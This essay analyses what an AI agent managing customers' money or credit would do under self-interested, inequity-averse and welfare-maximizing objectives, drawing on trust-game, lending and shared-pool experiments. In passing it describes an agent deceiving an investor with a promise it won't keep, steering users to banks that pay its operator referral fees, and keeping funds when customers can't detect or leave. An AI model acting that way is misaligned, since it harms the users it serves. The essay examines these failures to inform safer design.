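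Without repeat dealing or a registry, lenders rightly expected defaults and the market collapsed. Adding a registry substantially raised both repayment and lending. The published version, Brown and Zehnder (2007), attributes this to borrowers expecting that a good record would get them more credit. Where repeat dealing was possible, lending did well even without a registry, because borrowers wanted to keep their lender. Adding a registry in that case had little effect on how well the market worked overall, but it led to fewer lasting relationships and made it harder for lenders to take a large share of the gains.

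An AI agent's customers are often in the first kind of market. If an operator can relaunch a misbehaving agent under a new name, new customers won't know about the old one unless someone keeps a record tied to the operator.

The threat of losing a lender also depends on the borrower needing the lender's money. *The Threat of Exclusion and Implicit Contracting* (Brown and Serra-Garcia, 2016) reduced that need in one of two versions of a lending experiment. Each lender and borrower stayed paired for seven rounds. The lender could lend up to 10 units per round and name a repayment, and the loan tripled in value for the borrower. In one version, borrowers who defaulted had to cash out at once and needed a new loan to invest again. In the other, they kept the principal and reinvested it every round until the end.

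| | Defaulters must cash out | Defaulters keep the principal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with a repaid loan in round 1 | 73% | 44% |
| Pairs with repaid loans in each of the first five rounds | 48% | 12% |
| Average loan | 6.90 | 5.00 |
| Lender's earnings per round | 13.04 | 10.74 |
| Borrower's earnings per round | 17.98 | 20.20 |

Lenders earned 10 per round without lending, so they gained little by lending to borrowers who could keep the principal. In both versions, lenders asked for an average repayment of a little under twice the loan, which would have split the gains about equally. But borrowers defaulted more, lenders offered less, and borrowers turned down more of the loans.

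In the running example, suppose the trustee can keep x and triple it again each round. It can then spend 2x, reinvest x, and collect the last x when the game ends. Its expected total from betrayal is 2x/(1 − p) + x instead of 3x, so returning y is worthwhile only if y ≤ px, rather than y ≤ 3px. The investor needs at least x back, so with constant stakes no p below 1 is high enough to keep a self-interested trustee honest. An AI agent that can move a customer's money into an account it controls, and trade with it there, is in the same position as these borrowers.

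Brown and Serra-Garcia show that, in theory, lenders can sustain repayment by starting with small loans and increasing them over time. In their experiment, some lenders started smaller when defaulters could keep the principal, but borrowers were more likely to reject small first loans. When two lenders competed for each borrower, interest rates were lower and fewer relationships broke down early, though lasting relationships were still rarer when defaulters could keep the principal.

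### What self-interested agents learned from each other

Human borrowers may repay partly from habit or conscience, so their behavior is an imperfect guide to what an AI would do. In *Building Socially Intelligent AI Systems*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) had neural networks learn the trust game by playing one another, guided only by their own payoffs and with no data on how people play. Under certain conditions, the networks learned to send and return money much as people do in experiments. The researchers, quoted in UNSW BusinessThink's *Building socially intelligent AI*, explain that the networks learned this while playing with fixed partners, and that cooperation depended on how much the networks remembered and how heavily they weighted future rewards.

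Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, used much simpler agents, which makes it easier to see how such learning works. Each agent keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation, where the situation is what both players did last time. After each round it updates the score of the action it took:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score available next)

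Here α is the learning rate, which determines how fast new experience overwrites old, and γ is the discount factor. Two agents took turns as investor and trustee. In the main simulations, the investor sent either everything or nothing, and the trustee returned either half of the tripled amount or nothing.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agents at first behaved as backward induction predicts. Trustees earned more by betraying, investors lost money, and within about a hundred rounds investors had mostly stopped investing. Betrayal then stopped paying too, because trustees had no money to keep. Trustees began to favor returning money, and investors learned to invest after a fair return and withhold after a betrayal. Each change reinforced the other, and after roughly a million rounds trust was stable. Trust failed to develop when agents cared little about the future (low γ) or quickly forgot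 the past (high α).

So agents with no concern for each other can learn to trust and to repay, and nobody had to program the investors to punish betrayal. Zheng and colleagues also varied the share that a cooperating trustee returned. Trust emerged only if the share was between 1/3, where the investor breaks even, and about 0.8. The upper limit hardly moved when they changed the multiplier. They interpret this limit as a desire for a fair division. A simpler explanation, since the agents' scores contain only their own payoffs, is that above some share the trustee gives up more by repaying than it gains from future investment. The condition y ≤ 3px predicts such a limit at 0.9 for agents with this γ, whatever the multiplier. The match is only rough, partly because these agents switched roles and sometimes acted at random.

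The experiment can't show that self-interested agents choose fair terms, because the researchers let a trustee return only half or nothing. It couldn't discover that returning 34% would keep the investor just as loyal. The agents also learned to be trustworthy by first betraying each other, which is harmless in a simulation but would be expensive for real customers. The agents were tiny programs with a handful of situations to remember, so they are better evidence about the incentives than about how a modern language model agent would behave.

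In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) point to similar behavior in people. Experienced players trust much less in repeated games of known length than in games with an indefinite end. They also acknowledge that other learning models might reproduce the same patterns.

A self-interested AI can also be the investor, for example when it grants credit. Nobandegani and colleagues checked their break-even rule by simulating ten investors that learned from experience over 20,000 rounds. The investors learned to send nothing to a trustee that returned half the tripled money half the time, and everything to one that returned all of it half the time. A lender that follows this rule lends either the maximum or nothing, so a borrower whose prospects slip from just above break-even to just below loses all its credit, however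 long it has been a customer.

### Where self-interest works and where it fails

There is a reasonable case for a self-interested AI. Its objective is easy to specify because the operator already measures its own profit and doesn't need to estimate what a customer gains. The AI is also fairly predictable, since a customer who knows the objective can work out roughly when it will keep its side of a deal. The customer can't do this with a generous AI if nobody knows how generous it is. An AI that really follows this objective also won't give discounts just because customers ask, as the shop agent in Project Vend did despite its instructions to make a profit.

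Competition can partly replace fairness. If a rival returns 30 units, an AI that returns 21 loses its customers, so it has to match the rival. Buying an ordinary product from a self-interested seller works this way, and it usually works well. But competition restrains the AI only through the threat of losing customers, so its effect depends on how likely a betrayal is to drive them away.

Call that chance c. By keeping everything, the AI gains y now and puts its future earnings at risk with probability c. Those earnings are worth p(3x − y)/(1 − p), so honest return is worth it when

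y ≤ c × p(3x − y)/(1 − p)

For an equal split, this means c must be at least (1 − p)/p. After a betrayal, the AI must lose at least one customer in nine if p = 0.9, and at least two in three if p = 0.6. In Brown and Serra-Garcia's experiment, lenders offered another loan after 62% of defaults even when defaulters had to cash out. If investors in the running example were that forgiving and resumed on the same terms, c would be 0.38, and an equal split would need p ≥ 0.72 instead of 0.5.

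A self-interested AI fails its customers when p or c falls. If it learns that a customer is about to close an account, p drops, perhaps from 0.9 to 0.4. The most it will return on 20 units then drops from 54 to 24, without warning to the customer. For customers who can't leave, c is always close to zero. A worker whose employer chose the pension provider, or a saver who would pay a heavy exit charge, can know that the AI is taking too much and still be unable to penalise it. A long relationship doesn't help them, because the AI doesn't risk losing their future business.

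Harm that customers don't see has the same effect, and it may be the most common problem, since people use these agents to avoid checking everything themselves. Suppose the savings agent's operator charges $60 a year and keeps 90% of its users from one year to the next. A user's future subscriptions are then worth 0.9 × 60/0.1 = $540. If the agent chooses the bank that pays the operator a $30 referral fee, the user loses $50 in interest. This choice is profitable for the operator unless it drives away more than about one user in 18, and users who don't compare banks have no reason to leave.

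## What an inequity-averse AI does

An inequity-averse agent loses utility whenever it ends up with more than the user. Unlike a self-interested agent, it can therefore have a reason to return money in the last round or when the user isn't checking.

The standard formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, who wanted to explain why people share in some experiments and act selfishly in others. With two players, each player's utility is

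own payoff − α × (amount by which the player is behind) − β × (amount by which the player is ahead)

Only one penalty can apply at a time. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.6. A player who gets 30 while the other gets 10 has a utility of 30 − 0.6 × 20 = 18. If the payoffs are reversed, the player's utility is 10 − 1 × 20 = −10. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. Someone with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar, which seems implausible.

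*ERC* (Ockenfels and Bolton, 2000) also assumes that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing, but has them compare themselves with the group's average. If an AI finishes with 20 and its two clients with 30 and 10, it has exactly the average and incurs no penalty. Fehr and Schmidt's version would penalize it for both gaps. Neither version penalizes the gap between the two clients itself, so an AI that manages several people's money would need a separate rule to treat them equally. With only two players, the main difference is that Ockenfels and Bolton's trustee stops just short of an equal split, because the penalty for a tiny lead is almost zero.

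### How much the trustee returns

Suppose an AI trustee with Fehr and Schmidt's objective plays one round of the running example and is ahead. Returning one unit costs it 1 and gives the investor 1, so its lead shrinks by 2 and its penalty by 2β. This is worthwhile if 2β is more than 1, so β must be above 1/2. The same calculation applies to every unit until the lead is gone. One more unit would then put the AI behind, which it never wants. The AI therefore returns money until

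3x − y = 20 − x + y

which gives y = 2x − 10. If x is 5 or less, the AI isn't ahead even when it keeps everything, so it returns nothing. If β is below 1/2, it returns nothing whatever the investor sends.

| Sent (x) | Returned (y) | Investor | Trustee | Investor's gain from sending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 | −5 |
| 8 | 6 | 18 | 18 | −2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | +10 |

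An investor who sends all 20 units gets 30 back, because the AI splits the resulting 60 equally. The AI does this without any threat from the investor, and would do the same in a round it knew was the last.

But an investor who sends fewer than 10 units loses money, and a sensible person would test an unfamiliar AI with a small amount. Someone who sent 1 unit, then 2, and so on up to 9 would lose money every time, 25 units in total. The AI would return nothing the first five times, just as a completely selfish AI would. Most people would stop long before they discovered that the AI shares large amounts equally. Starting small protects a lender from a dishonest borrower in Brown and Serra-Garcia's lending model, but here it makes a fair partner look dishonest. The investor has to risk more than half the endowment to find out that the AI is fair.

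The formula is also very sensitive to β near 1/2. If the investor sends 20, an AI with β = 0.51 returns 30 and one with β = 0.49 returns nothing. In a dictator game, where one player decides how much of a sum to give the other, the formula predicts that the player gives either half or nothing. But in an experiment Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of people gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest fixing this by making each extra dollar of lead reduce utility more than the one before. A designer who keeps the simpler formula should set β well above 1/2, especially if transfers are costly. If a fee takes 20% of whatever the AI returns, each unit returned closes the gap by only 1.8, so β has to exceed 0.56.

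### What counts as starting wealth

The small-stake problem arises because the AI, as trustee, starts with nothing while the investor has 20 units. The AI tries to correct this inequality by keeping the first units it receives.

If the trustee also starts with 20, the investor still finishes with 20 − x + y, but the trustee finishes with 20 + 3x − y. These amounts are equal when y = 2x. Both then finish with 20 + x, so the investor profits from any investment.

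| Sent (x) | Returned if the trustee starts with 0 | Investor's gain | Returned if the trustee starts with 20 | Investor's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | −5 | 10 | +5 |
| 8 | 6 | −2 | 16 | +8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | +10 |
| 20 | 30 | +10 | 40 | +20 |

The objective, including α and β, is the same in both cases. In general, if the investor starts with E units and the trustee with W, the investor gains only by sending more than (E − W)/2.

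Unlike a person, an AI has no bank balance, so its starting wealth is whatever its designer decides to count. If the designer counts the operator's assets, the AI may give money away. For example, an AI credited with 60 units would give 20 to an investor who had 20 and sent nothing, leaving each with 40.

Fehr and Schmidt treat equal payoffs as fair because participants enter the laboratory as equals and get their roles at random. They add that the right comparison in other settings is an empirical question. A user who spent years saving $10,000 and a program that manages the money for a company are not equals in this sense, and there is no obvious reason they should finish with the same amount.

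Descriptions of fairness can imply different returns, even within one study. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* (van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues, 2020) reports a trust game in which investors had 10 tokens and normally expected the amount they sent to be multiplied by 4. The paper describes inequity-averse trustees as returning half the multiplied amount, but its formula compares final balances, including the tokens the investor kept. If an investor sends all 10 tokens, the trustee returns 20 under both versions. If the investor sends only 2, each side has 8 tokens, so under the formula the trustee returns nothing and the investor loses 2 tokens. Returning half the multiplied amount would instead give the investor 4 tokens, a gain of 2.

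With realistic growth rates, the choice matters even more. Suppose a user gives an agent their entire $10,000, and it grows by 4% to $10,400. If the agent starts from zero and equalizes final balances, it returns $5,200 and keeps $5,200 for its operator. Returning half of what it holds gives the same result. The user loses $4,800 even though the agent has followed its fairness objective perfectly. A user can't gain under either rule unless the money more than doubles.

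Comparing gains avoids this. The user gains y − x, and in the running example the trustee gains 3x − y, so their gains are equal when y = 2x. This is the same return as when both sides start with 20. For the savings account, the agent would return $10,200 and keep $200. It wouldn't need to know how rich anyone is, and the user would gain from any investment that grows.

A designer who chooses this rule should also decide what happens when an investment loses money. If the $10,000 falls to $9,000, equalizing gains requires the operator to pay the user $500, so that each loses $500. Many operators would refuse to insure their users against losses this way, but an agent that shares only profits doesn't equalize gains.

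Half the profit is also a very high fee for moving money to a better account. A loyal agent would get the user the full $400, minus a fee agreed in advance. Splitting the gains equally makes more sense when both sides contribute something comparable, such as a supplier's goods and a retailer's customers.

### Whether the AI should mind being behind

The trustee's return doesn't depend on α, because sending money back can only put the AI further behind. But α matters if the AI can reduce the other side's payoff or refuse a deal. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that someone who is behind will give up $1 to reduce the payoff of the person ahead by (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $2 if α = 1 and $1.25 if α = 4. An AI with this objective would act as if it resented humans who were doing better.

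Consider a savings agent that earns nothing itself and can choose between two banks that pay no referral fee. On a $10,000 deposit, the first pays the user 4%, or $400 a year, and the second pays 3%, or $300. The agent is behind by the full amount of the user's interest, so with α = 1 its utility is −400 at the first bank and −300 at the second. It picks the second to narrow the gap, which costs the user $100 a year. This problem would be common because users will usually gain more from an account than the agent does.

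An AI lender can make a similar mistake. Say it has 20 units, must lend all or nothing, and knows that the borrower will triple the money and repay 21. The loan would leave the AI with 21 and the borrower with 39. If α = 1 and β = 0.6, lending gives the AI a utility of 21 − 18 = 3, while refusing gives it 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8, so it refuses a loan that would make both sides richer.

So there is a good case for setting α to zero. That is outside the range Fehr and Schmidt assume for people, but an AI doesn't need to have human envy. The AI would then make the loan above and would no longer prefer the 3% bank.

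With α = 0, an AI that is behind cares only about its own payoff. It earns nothing at either bank, so it is indifferent between the 4% bank and the other one, and a referral fee would still decide its choice.

Setting α to zero also weakens an AI's bargaining position. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences accepts a share of at least α/(1 + 2α). This is a quarter if α = 0.5 and a third if α = 1, but if α = 0 the responder accepts any positive amount. Fehr and Schmidt calculate, from their estimate of how many people reject low offers, that even a selfish proposer should offer a stranger a third. But a proposer who knew that an AI had α = 0 could offer it almost nothing. The designer could prevent this without making the AI envious by requiring it to refuse any offer below a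 set minimum.

Aversion to being ahead can be expensive too. In the running example, an AI investor starts 20 units ahead of the trustee. Each unit it sends costs it 1 and gives the trustee 3, which closes the gap by 4. An AI with β above 1/4 therefore sends 5 units even to a trustee who is certain to keep everything. The trustee can collect 15 units this way in every round.

### Whether people have these preferences

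Much of the evidence comes from ultimatum games. According to Fehr and Schmidt, the vast majority of offers are between 40% and 50% of the sum, almost none are below 20%, and responders often reject low offers. This holds even when the stakes are fairly high. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer.

To fit these results, Fehr and Schmidt suggest that about 30% of people have β = 0, 30% have β = 0.25 and 40% have β = 0.6. Only the last group would return anything in one round of the running example. If the investor sent 10, these trustees would each return 10, so the average return across all trustees would be 4. If the trustee also started with 20, the average would be 8. The average in Johnson and Mislin's pooled experiments corresponds to about 11. That figure combines experiments with many different designs, but it suggests that trustees also have other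 motives.

van Baar and colleagues separated some of these motives by changing the multiplier without the investor's knowledge. An investor who sends 10 tokens and believes that the multiplier is 4 would expect about 20 back. If the multiplier is really 6, the trustee has 60 tokens and can either return half, which is 30, or just the 20 that the investor expects. If it is really 2, the trustee has only 20 tokens, so half is 10 and meeting the expectation takes everything.

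In the group's earlier work, about 40% of trustees were mainly inequity-averse and returned half in every case. About 10% tried to return what the investor expected, and another 10% returned little or nothing. The remaining 40% either returned half or returned what the investor expected, whichever let them keep more, so they returned 20 from the 60 tokens and 10 from the 20. Two later studies found a broadly similar mix, although the participants were all Dutch students.

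The last group would be hard to detect in an ordinary trust game, where both principles lead to the same return. An AI trained to imitate human trustees could learn this group's habit. It would then pay users what they expected when a fund did unusually well, and appeal to equal sharing when the fund did badly. A designer who wants an inequity-averse AI should therefore test it in cases where it has more information than the user about how much money there is.

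Competition can also hide fair preferences. When several proposers compete to make a deal with one responder, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that the responder gets the entire gain, however inequity-averse the proposers are. A proposer who is outbid gets nothing and also ends up with less than the responder, so each one prefers to offer a little more. Fair-minded AI lenders competing for the same borrower would therefore give up their profit just as selfish ones would, and this wouldn't show how they would treat a borrower who had no other lender.

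### The dispute over the evidence

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used research on inequity aversion as a case study of how their field should tighten its standards. They argued that the data didn't support Fehr and Schmidt's claims. They objected that Fehr and Schmidt hadn't properly derived their mix of α and β from the ultimatum game before applying it to other games, and that they had changed the mix to explain new data.

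In their reply, *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) say that they never claimed to have found the only mix that fits and that they had described their original test as crude. Three later papers about contracts did use a simpler mix, with 60% of people selfish and 40% having α = 2 and β = 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt explain that solving those games with four types of people would have been very tedious, and that they used the same simpler mix in all three papers. The change doesn't affect the trustee in the running example, since 40% of trustees return money under either mix.

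Fehr and Schmidt concede more about individual behavior. In one contract experiment, where employers could reward effort with a voluntary bonus, workers' average effort was 5.2, close to the model's prediction of 5.4, but the average bonus was 10.4 when the model predicted 6.2. Many employers paid something between nothing and an equal split, and many were inconsistent from one round to the next. Fehr and Schmidt accept in their reply that people have other motives too, such as reciprocity and a wish to raise the group's total.

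Catherine Eckel and Herb Gintis defended the model in *Blaming the messenger*, citing considerable research that supports inequality aversion. Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had refuted any of their factual claims, but they also said that social preferences are real and that economists have neglected them for too long. So the dispute is mainly about whether this particular formula explains people's behavior, and it seems safest to treat the formula as a rough description of averages. This limitation matters less to someone designing an AI, who can choose α and β directly, than to someone predicting how a particular user will react to the AI.

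### Outcomes and intentions

Fehr and Schmidt's formula contains only payoffs, so it can't distinguish an investor who chose to trust from one who had no choice. In *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003) tested whether people make this distinction by comparing two games, one in which the first player could choose whether to trust and one in which that player had to. Their results contradicted models based only on outcomes and fit the idea that people reciprocate trust when they think it is intended.

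Cox and Deck (2006), in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable*, report the same pattern in a similar game. The first player can end it with $10 for each side or trust the second player. The second player then either cooperates, which gives the first player $15 and leaves $25, or keeps all $40. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts cooperation if

25 − 10β > 40 − 40β

which again means β > 1/2. With their mix of preferences, 40% of people should cooperate, whether or not the first player chose to trust.

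When the first player had chosen to trust, 21 of 33 second players cooperated, or 64%. In a second version, a coin flip replaced the first player's choice, and in a third, the second player just picked between the same two payoffs. Across these two versions, only 15 of 44 cooperated, or 34%, and Cox and Deck say that McCabe and colleagues found a similar rate when trust was compulsory. Concern about outcomes can explain why roughly a third cooperated, but not the rise to 64%, which is most likely due to reciprocity.

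Fehr and Schmidt anticipated part of this. They describe an ultimatum experiment in which some people rejected unequal offers even when a random device generated the offers, but people demanded more when a person chose the offer. They suggest that α and β can partly represent reactions to intentions, but their values would then have to change with the situation.

Second players also tolerated some doubt about the first player's intentions. Cox and Deck ran a version with a 25% chance that the computer would reverse the first player's choice, so that apparent trust might be an accident. Of the 20 second players who got to decide, 11 cooperated, which wasn't a significantly lower rate than in the normal game. But first players didn't seem to expect this, and only 34% of them chose to trust, compared with 50% in the normal game.

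An inequity-averse AI ignores intentions, which gives it one clear advantage over a person who reciprocates. People returned much less when the other person hadn't chosen to trust them. The AI would treat an employee whose company picked it as the pension provider exactly as well as a customer who chose it freely. But it would also share just as generously with someone who had cheated it the day before.

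Users will still judge the AI by what they think it intended. In the running example, an investor who sends 8 units gets 6 back while the AI keeps 18. The AI has equalized the final payoffs, but this probably looks like greed to the investor.

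## What a welfare-maximizing AI does

An inequity-averse AI lender may refuse a loan that would make both sides richer, because the borrower would gain more than the lender. A welfare-maximizing AI would make the loan. In its simplest form, it maximizes the sum of the two sides' payoffs. In the running example, that sum is 20 + 2x, which is highest when the investor sends all 20 units. The sum doesn't depend on how much the trustee returns, so an AI trustee with this objective would be indifferent between returning 30 of the resulting 60 units and keeping them all.

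### When the sum gives a reason to repay

In a continuing relationship, the amount the AI returns can affect later totals, because an investor who feels cheated may stop sending money. Suppose the investor sends 20 every round as long as the AI returns at least 30, and otherwise leaves for good. Each future round of investment adds 40 to the total, and returning 30 doesn't reduce the total. The AI therefore returns 30 if there is any chance of another round. A self-interested AI does so only if the probability of another round, p, is at least 0.5.

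This makes a sum-maximizing AI a better partner for customers who would notice a bad return and leave. But when the AI knows the round is the last, or the customer can't detect a bad return or can't leave, the AI is indifferent between repaying the money and keeping it, so a trivial factor can decide which it does. If transfers cost 1%, each unit returned lowers the total by 0.01, so the AI keeps everything. It also keeps everything if training has led it to value the operator's units even 1% more than the customer's.

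An AI that maximizes the sum can even have an incentive to lie. Before the last round, it can add 40 units to the total by getting the investor to send 20, and a promise to return 30 might persuade the investor to send it. Once the money has arrived, keeping the promise adds nothing to the total. A sum-maximizing AI therefore needs a separate ban on deception, just as a loyal agent does.

### Three ways to make the AI repay

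A designer can give the AI a reason to repay by assuming that money matters more to people who have less of it. Economists often represent this with logarithms, so that the AI maximizes

ln(20 − x + y) + ln(3x − y)

With logarithms, the value of one more unit is roughly 1 divided by what someone already has. If the investor has sent 10 and received nothing back, the investor has 10 and the AI has 30. A unit is then worth three times as much to the investor as to the AI, so the AI should return units until both have 20. In general, the AI returns y = 2x − 10, which is the equal split that an inequity-averse AI chooses when β is above 1/2. But an AI using logarithms has no such threshold, and it never turns down a gain for one side that leaves the other no worse off.

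Welfare-maximizing AIs share the inequity-averse AI's problem with small investments, and the result again depends on what counts as starting wealth. If the designer counts real assets, and the operator has $10 million while the user has $10,000, a dollar is worth 1,000 times as much to the user, so the AI would try to give the user some of the operator's own money too.

Another approach is to give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, define welfare as

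δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (sum of all payoffs)

where δ is between 0 and 1. Once the investor has sent x, the sum is fixed and the AI can only change the lowest payoff. Any δ above 0 therefore produces the equal split. If returning money costs a fee, δ only has to be larger than the fee. With a 20% fee, δ must exceed 0.2, whereas an inequity-averse AI would need β above 0.56.

This works only if the AI gives its own side's payoff no special weight. Charness and Rabin's formula for a person's preferences gives welfare a weight of λ and the person's own payoff a weight of 1 − λ. For an AI with these preferences that is ahead, returning a unit is worthwhile if

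λ × (1 + δ) > 1

With δ = 0.5, the AI keeps everything in the last round unless λ, the weight on welfare, is above 2/3. An operator who chose 60% welfare and 40% profit as a generous compromise would therefore get an AI that keeps everything in that round.

Some designers multiply the terms of the objective instead of adding them. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated tax planner that maximized total income times a measure of equality. In the trust game, this objective would again lead to an equal split, because the total is fixed when the AI decides what to return. The simulated taxpayers learned to lower their tax bills by shifting income from one year to another, so a designer should expect people to adapt to whatever formula the AI follows.

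The third option is to count only the human investor's payoff, 20 − x + y. The AI then returns everything, y = 3x, and the investor finishes with 20 + 2x. Even a cautious investor who sends 1 unit gains 2. But the operator earns nothing from the exchange, so it has to charge separately. If it charges a flat 5 units a round, users who send 3 or more still gain. This objective is very close to loyalty. The name "only the human" is slightly misleading, since the operator's owners are human too and the designer has decided not to count them.

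The table shows what each version returns in a last round.

| Sent (x) | Sum only | Logarithms, or extra weight on the worst off | Investor's payoff only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | anything from 0 to 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | anything from 0 to 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | anything from 0 to 60 | 30 | 60 |

Even with these changes, the AI needs separate protection against exploitation. Suppose it has 20 units and knows that the borrower will triple whatever it lends and keep everything. An AI that adds the payoffs lends all 20, and so does one that counts only the human's payoff. One that adds the logarithms of the payoffs lends 10. One that puts extra weight δ on the worst off lends 5 if δ is above 2/3 and all 20 if δ is below that.

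### Whether people prefer a larger total or equality

Users might accept a welfare-maximizing AI more readily if they make similar choices themselves. Charness and Rabin tested whether people do, using 29 simple games with 467 participants, mostly students in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one game, a player chose between 400 units for each person and a split that gave the player 375 and the other person 750. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that everyone will choose 400 each, because the alternative costs the player money and puts them behind the other person. About half chose the alternative, but they gave up only 25 cents or less by doing so.

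When the other person had made no earlier move, 97% of choices were consistent with some mix of self-interest, concern for the total and concern for the worst off, while 75% were consistent with inequity aversion. A flexible model can fit many choices without predicting much, so Charness and Rabin also looked at just the cases where each model allowed a single answer. In those cases, their model was right 87% of the time and inequity aversion was right 46% of the time.

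People were much less generous to someone who had been selfish. When the other player had first turned down 550 units each in the hope of getting 750, the share who made the 25-unit sacrifice fell from 48% to 7% in Barcelona and from 50% to 18% in Berkeley. An AI that follows the welfare formula alone would make the sacrifice either way, though Charness and Rabin's full model gives less weight to people who have behaved badly.

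Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, asked economics students in Berlin to choose among three ways of dividing money between themselves and two others. In one game, the student got 8 German marks (about $4) in every case, and the others got 16 and 5, 13 and 3, or 10 and 1. Fehr and Schmidt's formula favors the last option, which brings the richest person's amount closest to the student's, but 70% of students chose the first. When the first option paid the student 7 marks and the last paid 9, 77% still chose the first.

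In other games, a higher total meant a lower payoff for the worst off. Students who had 12 marks themselves could give the two others 11 and 2, 8 and 3, or 5 and 4. Compared with the first option, the last reduced the total from 25 to 21 but doubled the lowest payoff. More students chose the last option (53%) than the first (27%). In a statistical analysis of all the games, both the total and the lowest payoff influenced choices, while the two inequity-aversion models added little. Engelmann and Strobel point out that this could explain some behavior in the trust game, where trustees who return more when the investor has sent more may be helping whoever has less rather than returning a favor.

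In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) objected that economics students are a special group, because they chose the subject and learn in their first semester that a larger total is desirable. They repeated two of the games with other people in Munich and Zurich. In one game, the person choosing got 4 marks whichever option they picked, and the other two people got 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7.

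| Group | Chose the largest total | Chose the most equal split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economics students, Berlin (original) | 60% | 33% |
| Economics students, Munich | 58% | 28% |
| Other students, Munich | 25% | 54% |
| Economics students, Zurich | 53% | 31% |
| Other students and bank employees, Zurich | 33% | 52% |

Two of these researchers invented the inequity-aversion formula, so they had a stake in the result. But the difference between economists and everyone else is large, and it appeared in both cities. Political views had almost no effect. Fehr and colleagues also criticized the original statistical analysis. Several of its variables overlap, so the original researchers had to leave one out, and the conclusion about what matters depends on which one is left out.

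Fehr and colleagues also had some economics students play an ultimatum game first. Afterwards, the share choosing the largest total was 15 percentage points lower in the game above and 25 points lower in the other. They suspect that bargaining leads people to see each other as opponents. If so, people may care less about the total in a trust game, where each side can hurt the other, than when simply dividing money.

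Research with broader samples suggests that people also care about things these formulas leave out. In the later review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude that a considerable majority of people are averse to inequality or altruistic, and that only a minority are mainly selfish. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries and found that the source of inequality mattered substantially more to participants than the cost of reducing it. Participants decided whether to redistribute bonuses that real online workers had received for performance or by lottery. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, people were on average more willing to accept inequality that came from work, although most people in China and India opposed redistributing even lucky gains.

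A welfare formula that contains only payoffs gives the same result whether a user saved $10,000 over ten years or won it yesterday. Most users would probably expect an AI to respect their ownership of the money in either case. So these experiments give some support for giving extra weight to the worst off, but they don't justify an AI that redistributes its users' money.

### An AI that allocates a shared pool

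Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, trained an AI to maximize the total money that people take home, then tested it with real groups. Unlike the savings agent, this AI provides the resources and people are the trustees, as in lending. The experiment can therefore show how such an AI treats borrowers, but not whether it would repay an investor.

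Four people shared a pool that started at 200 units, which was also its maximum. In each round, a manager divided the pool among them, and each person decided how much of their share to give back. Whatever they gave back grew by 40% and returned to the pool. The game lasted up to 40 rounds, and players didn't know the number in advance. It ended early if the pool ran out.

The pool stays full if everyone keeps about 29% of what they get. If each of the four people gets 50 units, they each keep 14.3 and give back 35.7, which refills the pool to 200 (4 × 35.7 × 1.4). If one person keeps all 50 while the others continue as before, the pool falls to 150. That person gains 35.7 units immediately, and all four share the loss.

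Koster and colleagues compared the AI with three simple rules:

- The equal rule gives everyone a quarter of the pool.
- The proportional rule divides the pool according to what each person gave back in the previous round.
- The mixed rule averages the two.

To train the AI, the researchers first recorded 537 games in which people played under various managers. They then trained neural networks to imitate these players, and the AI learned by managing games between the imitations. Its reward was the total the players kept, with no bonus for equality and no earnings of its own. Finally, new groups of people played under the AI or one of the simple rules, with 40 groups for each.

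Under the equal rule, people could live off the others' repayments, and the pool usually collapsed. Only 5% of games reached round 40, compared with 30% under the mixed rule. Under the proportional rule, 60% of games reached round 40, but none with all four players still active. Anyone who gave back nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to give back and were out for good. In one simulated game, three players dropped out this way and the fourth had the pool to themselves.

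With the AI in charge, 65% of games lasted to the end, and in more than half of those, all four players were still active. The players took home about 150% more than under the proportional rule, the best of the three rules. The money was also more evenly distributed. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was just over 0.2 with the AI and just under 0.4 with the proportional rule. It was only about 0.1 under the other two rules, but that was because nobody got much.

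The AI treated people who didn't repay more gently than the proportional rule did. It often stopped giving them anything, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a fairly generous offer to bring them back. It favored people who repaid when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was nearly full. The AI was rewarded only for the total, but it learned to keep most people in the game because people with nothing can't contribute.

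### A simpler rule that players liked better

Koster and colleagues then wrote a rule that imitates this behavior. It mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares is

(pool ÷ 200)²²

Because the exponent is high, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows what the rule offers someone who gave back nothing in the previous round.

| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to someone who gave back nothing |
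| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | less than 0.1 |

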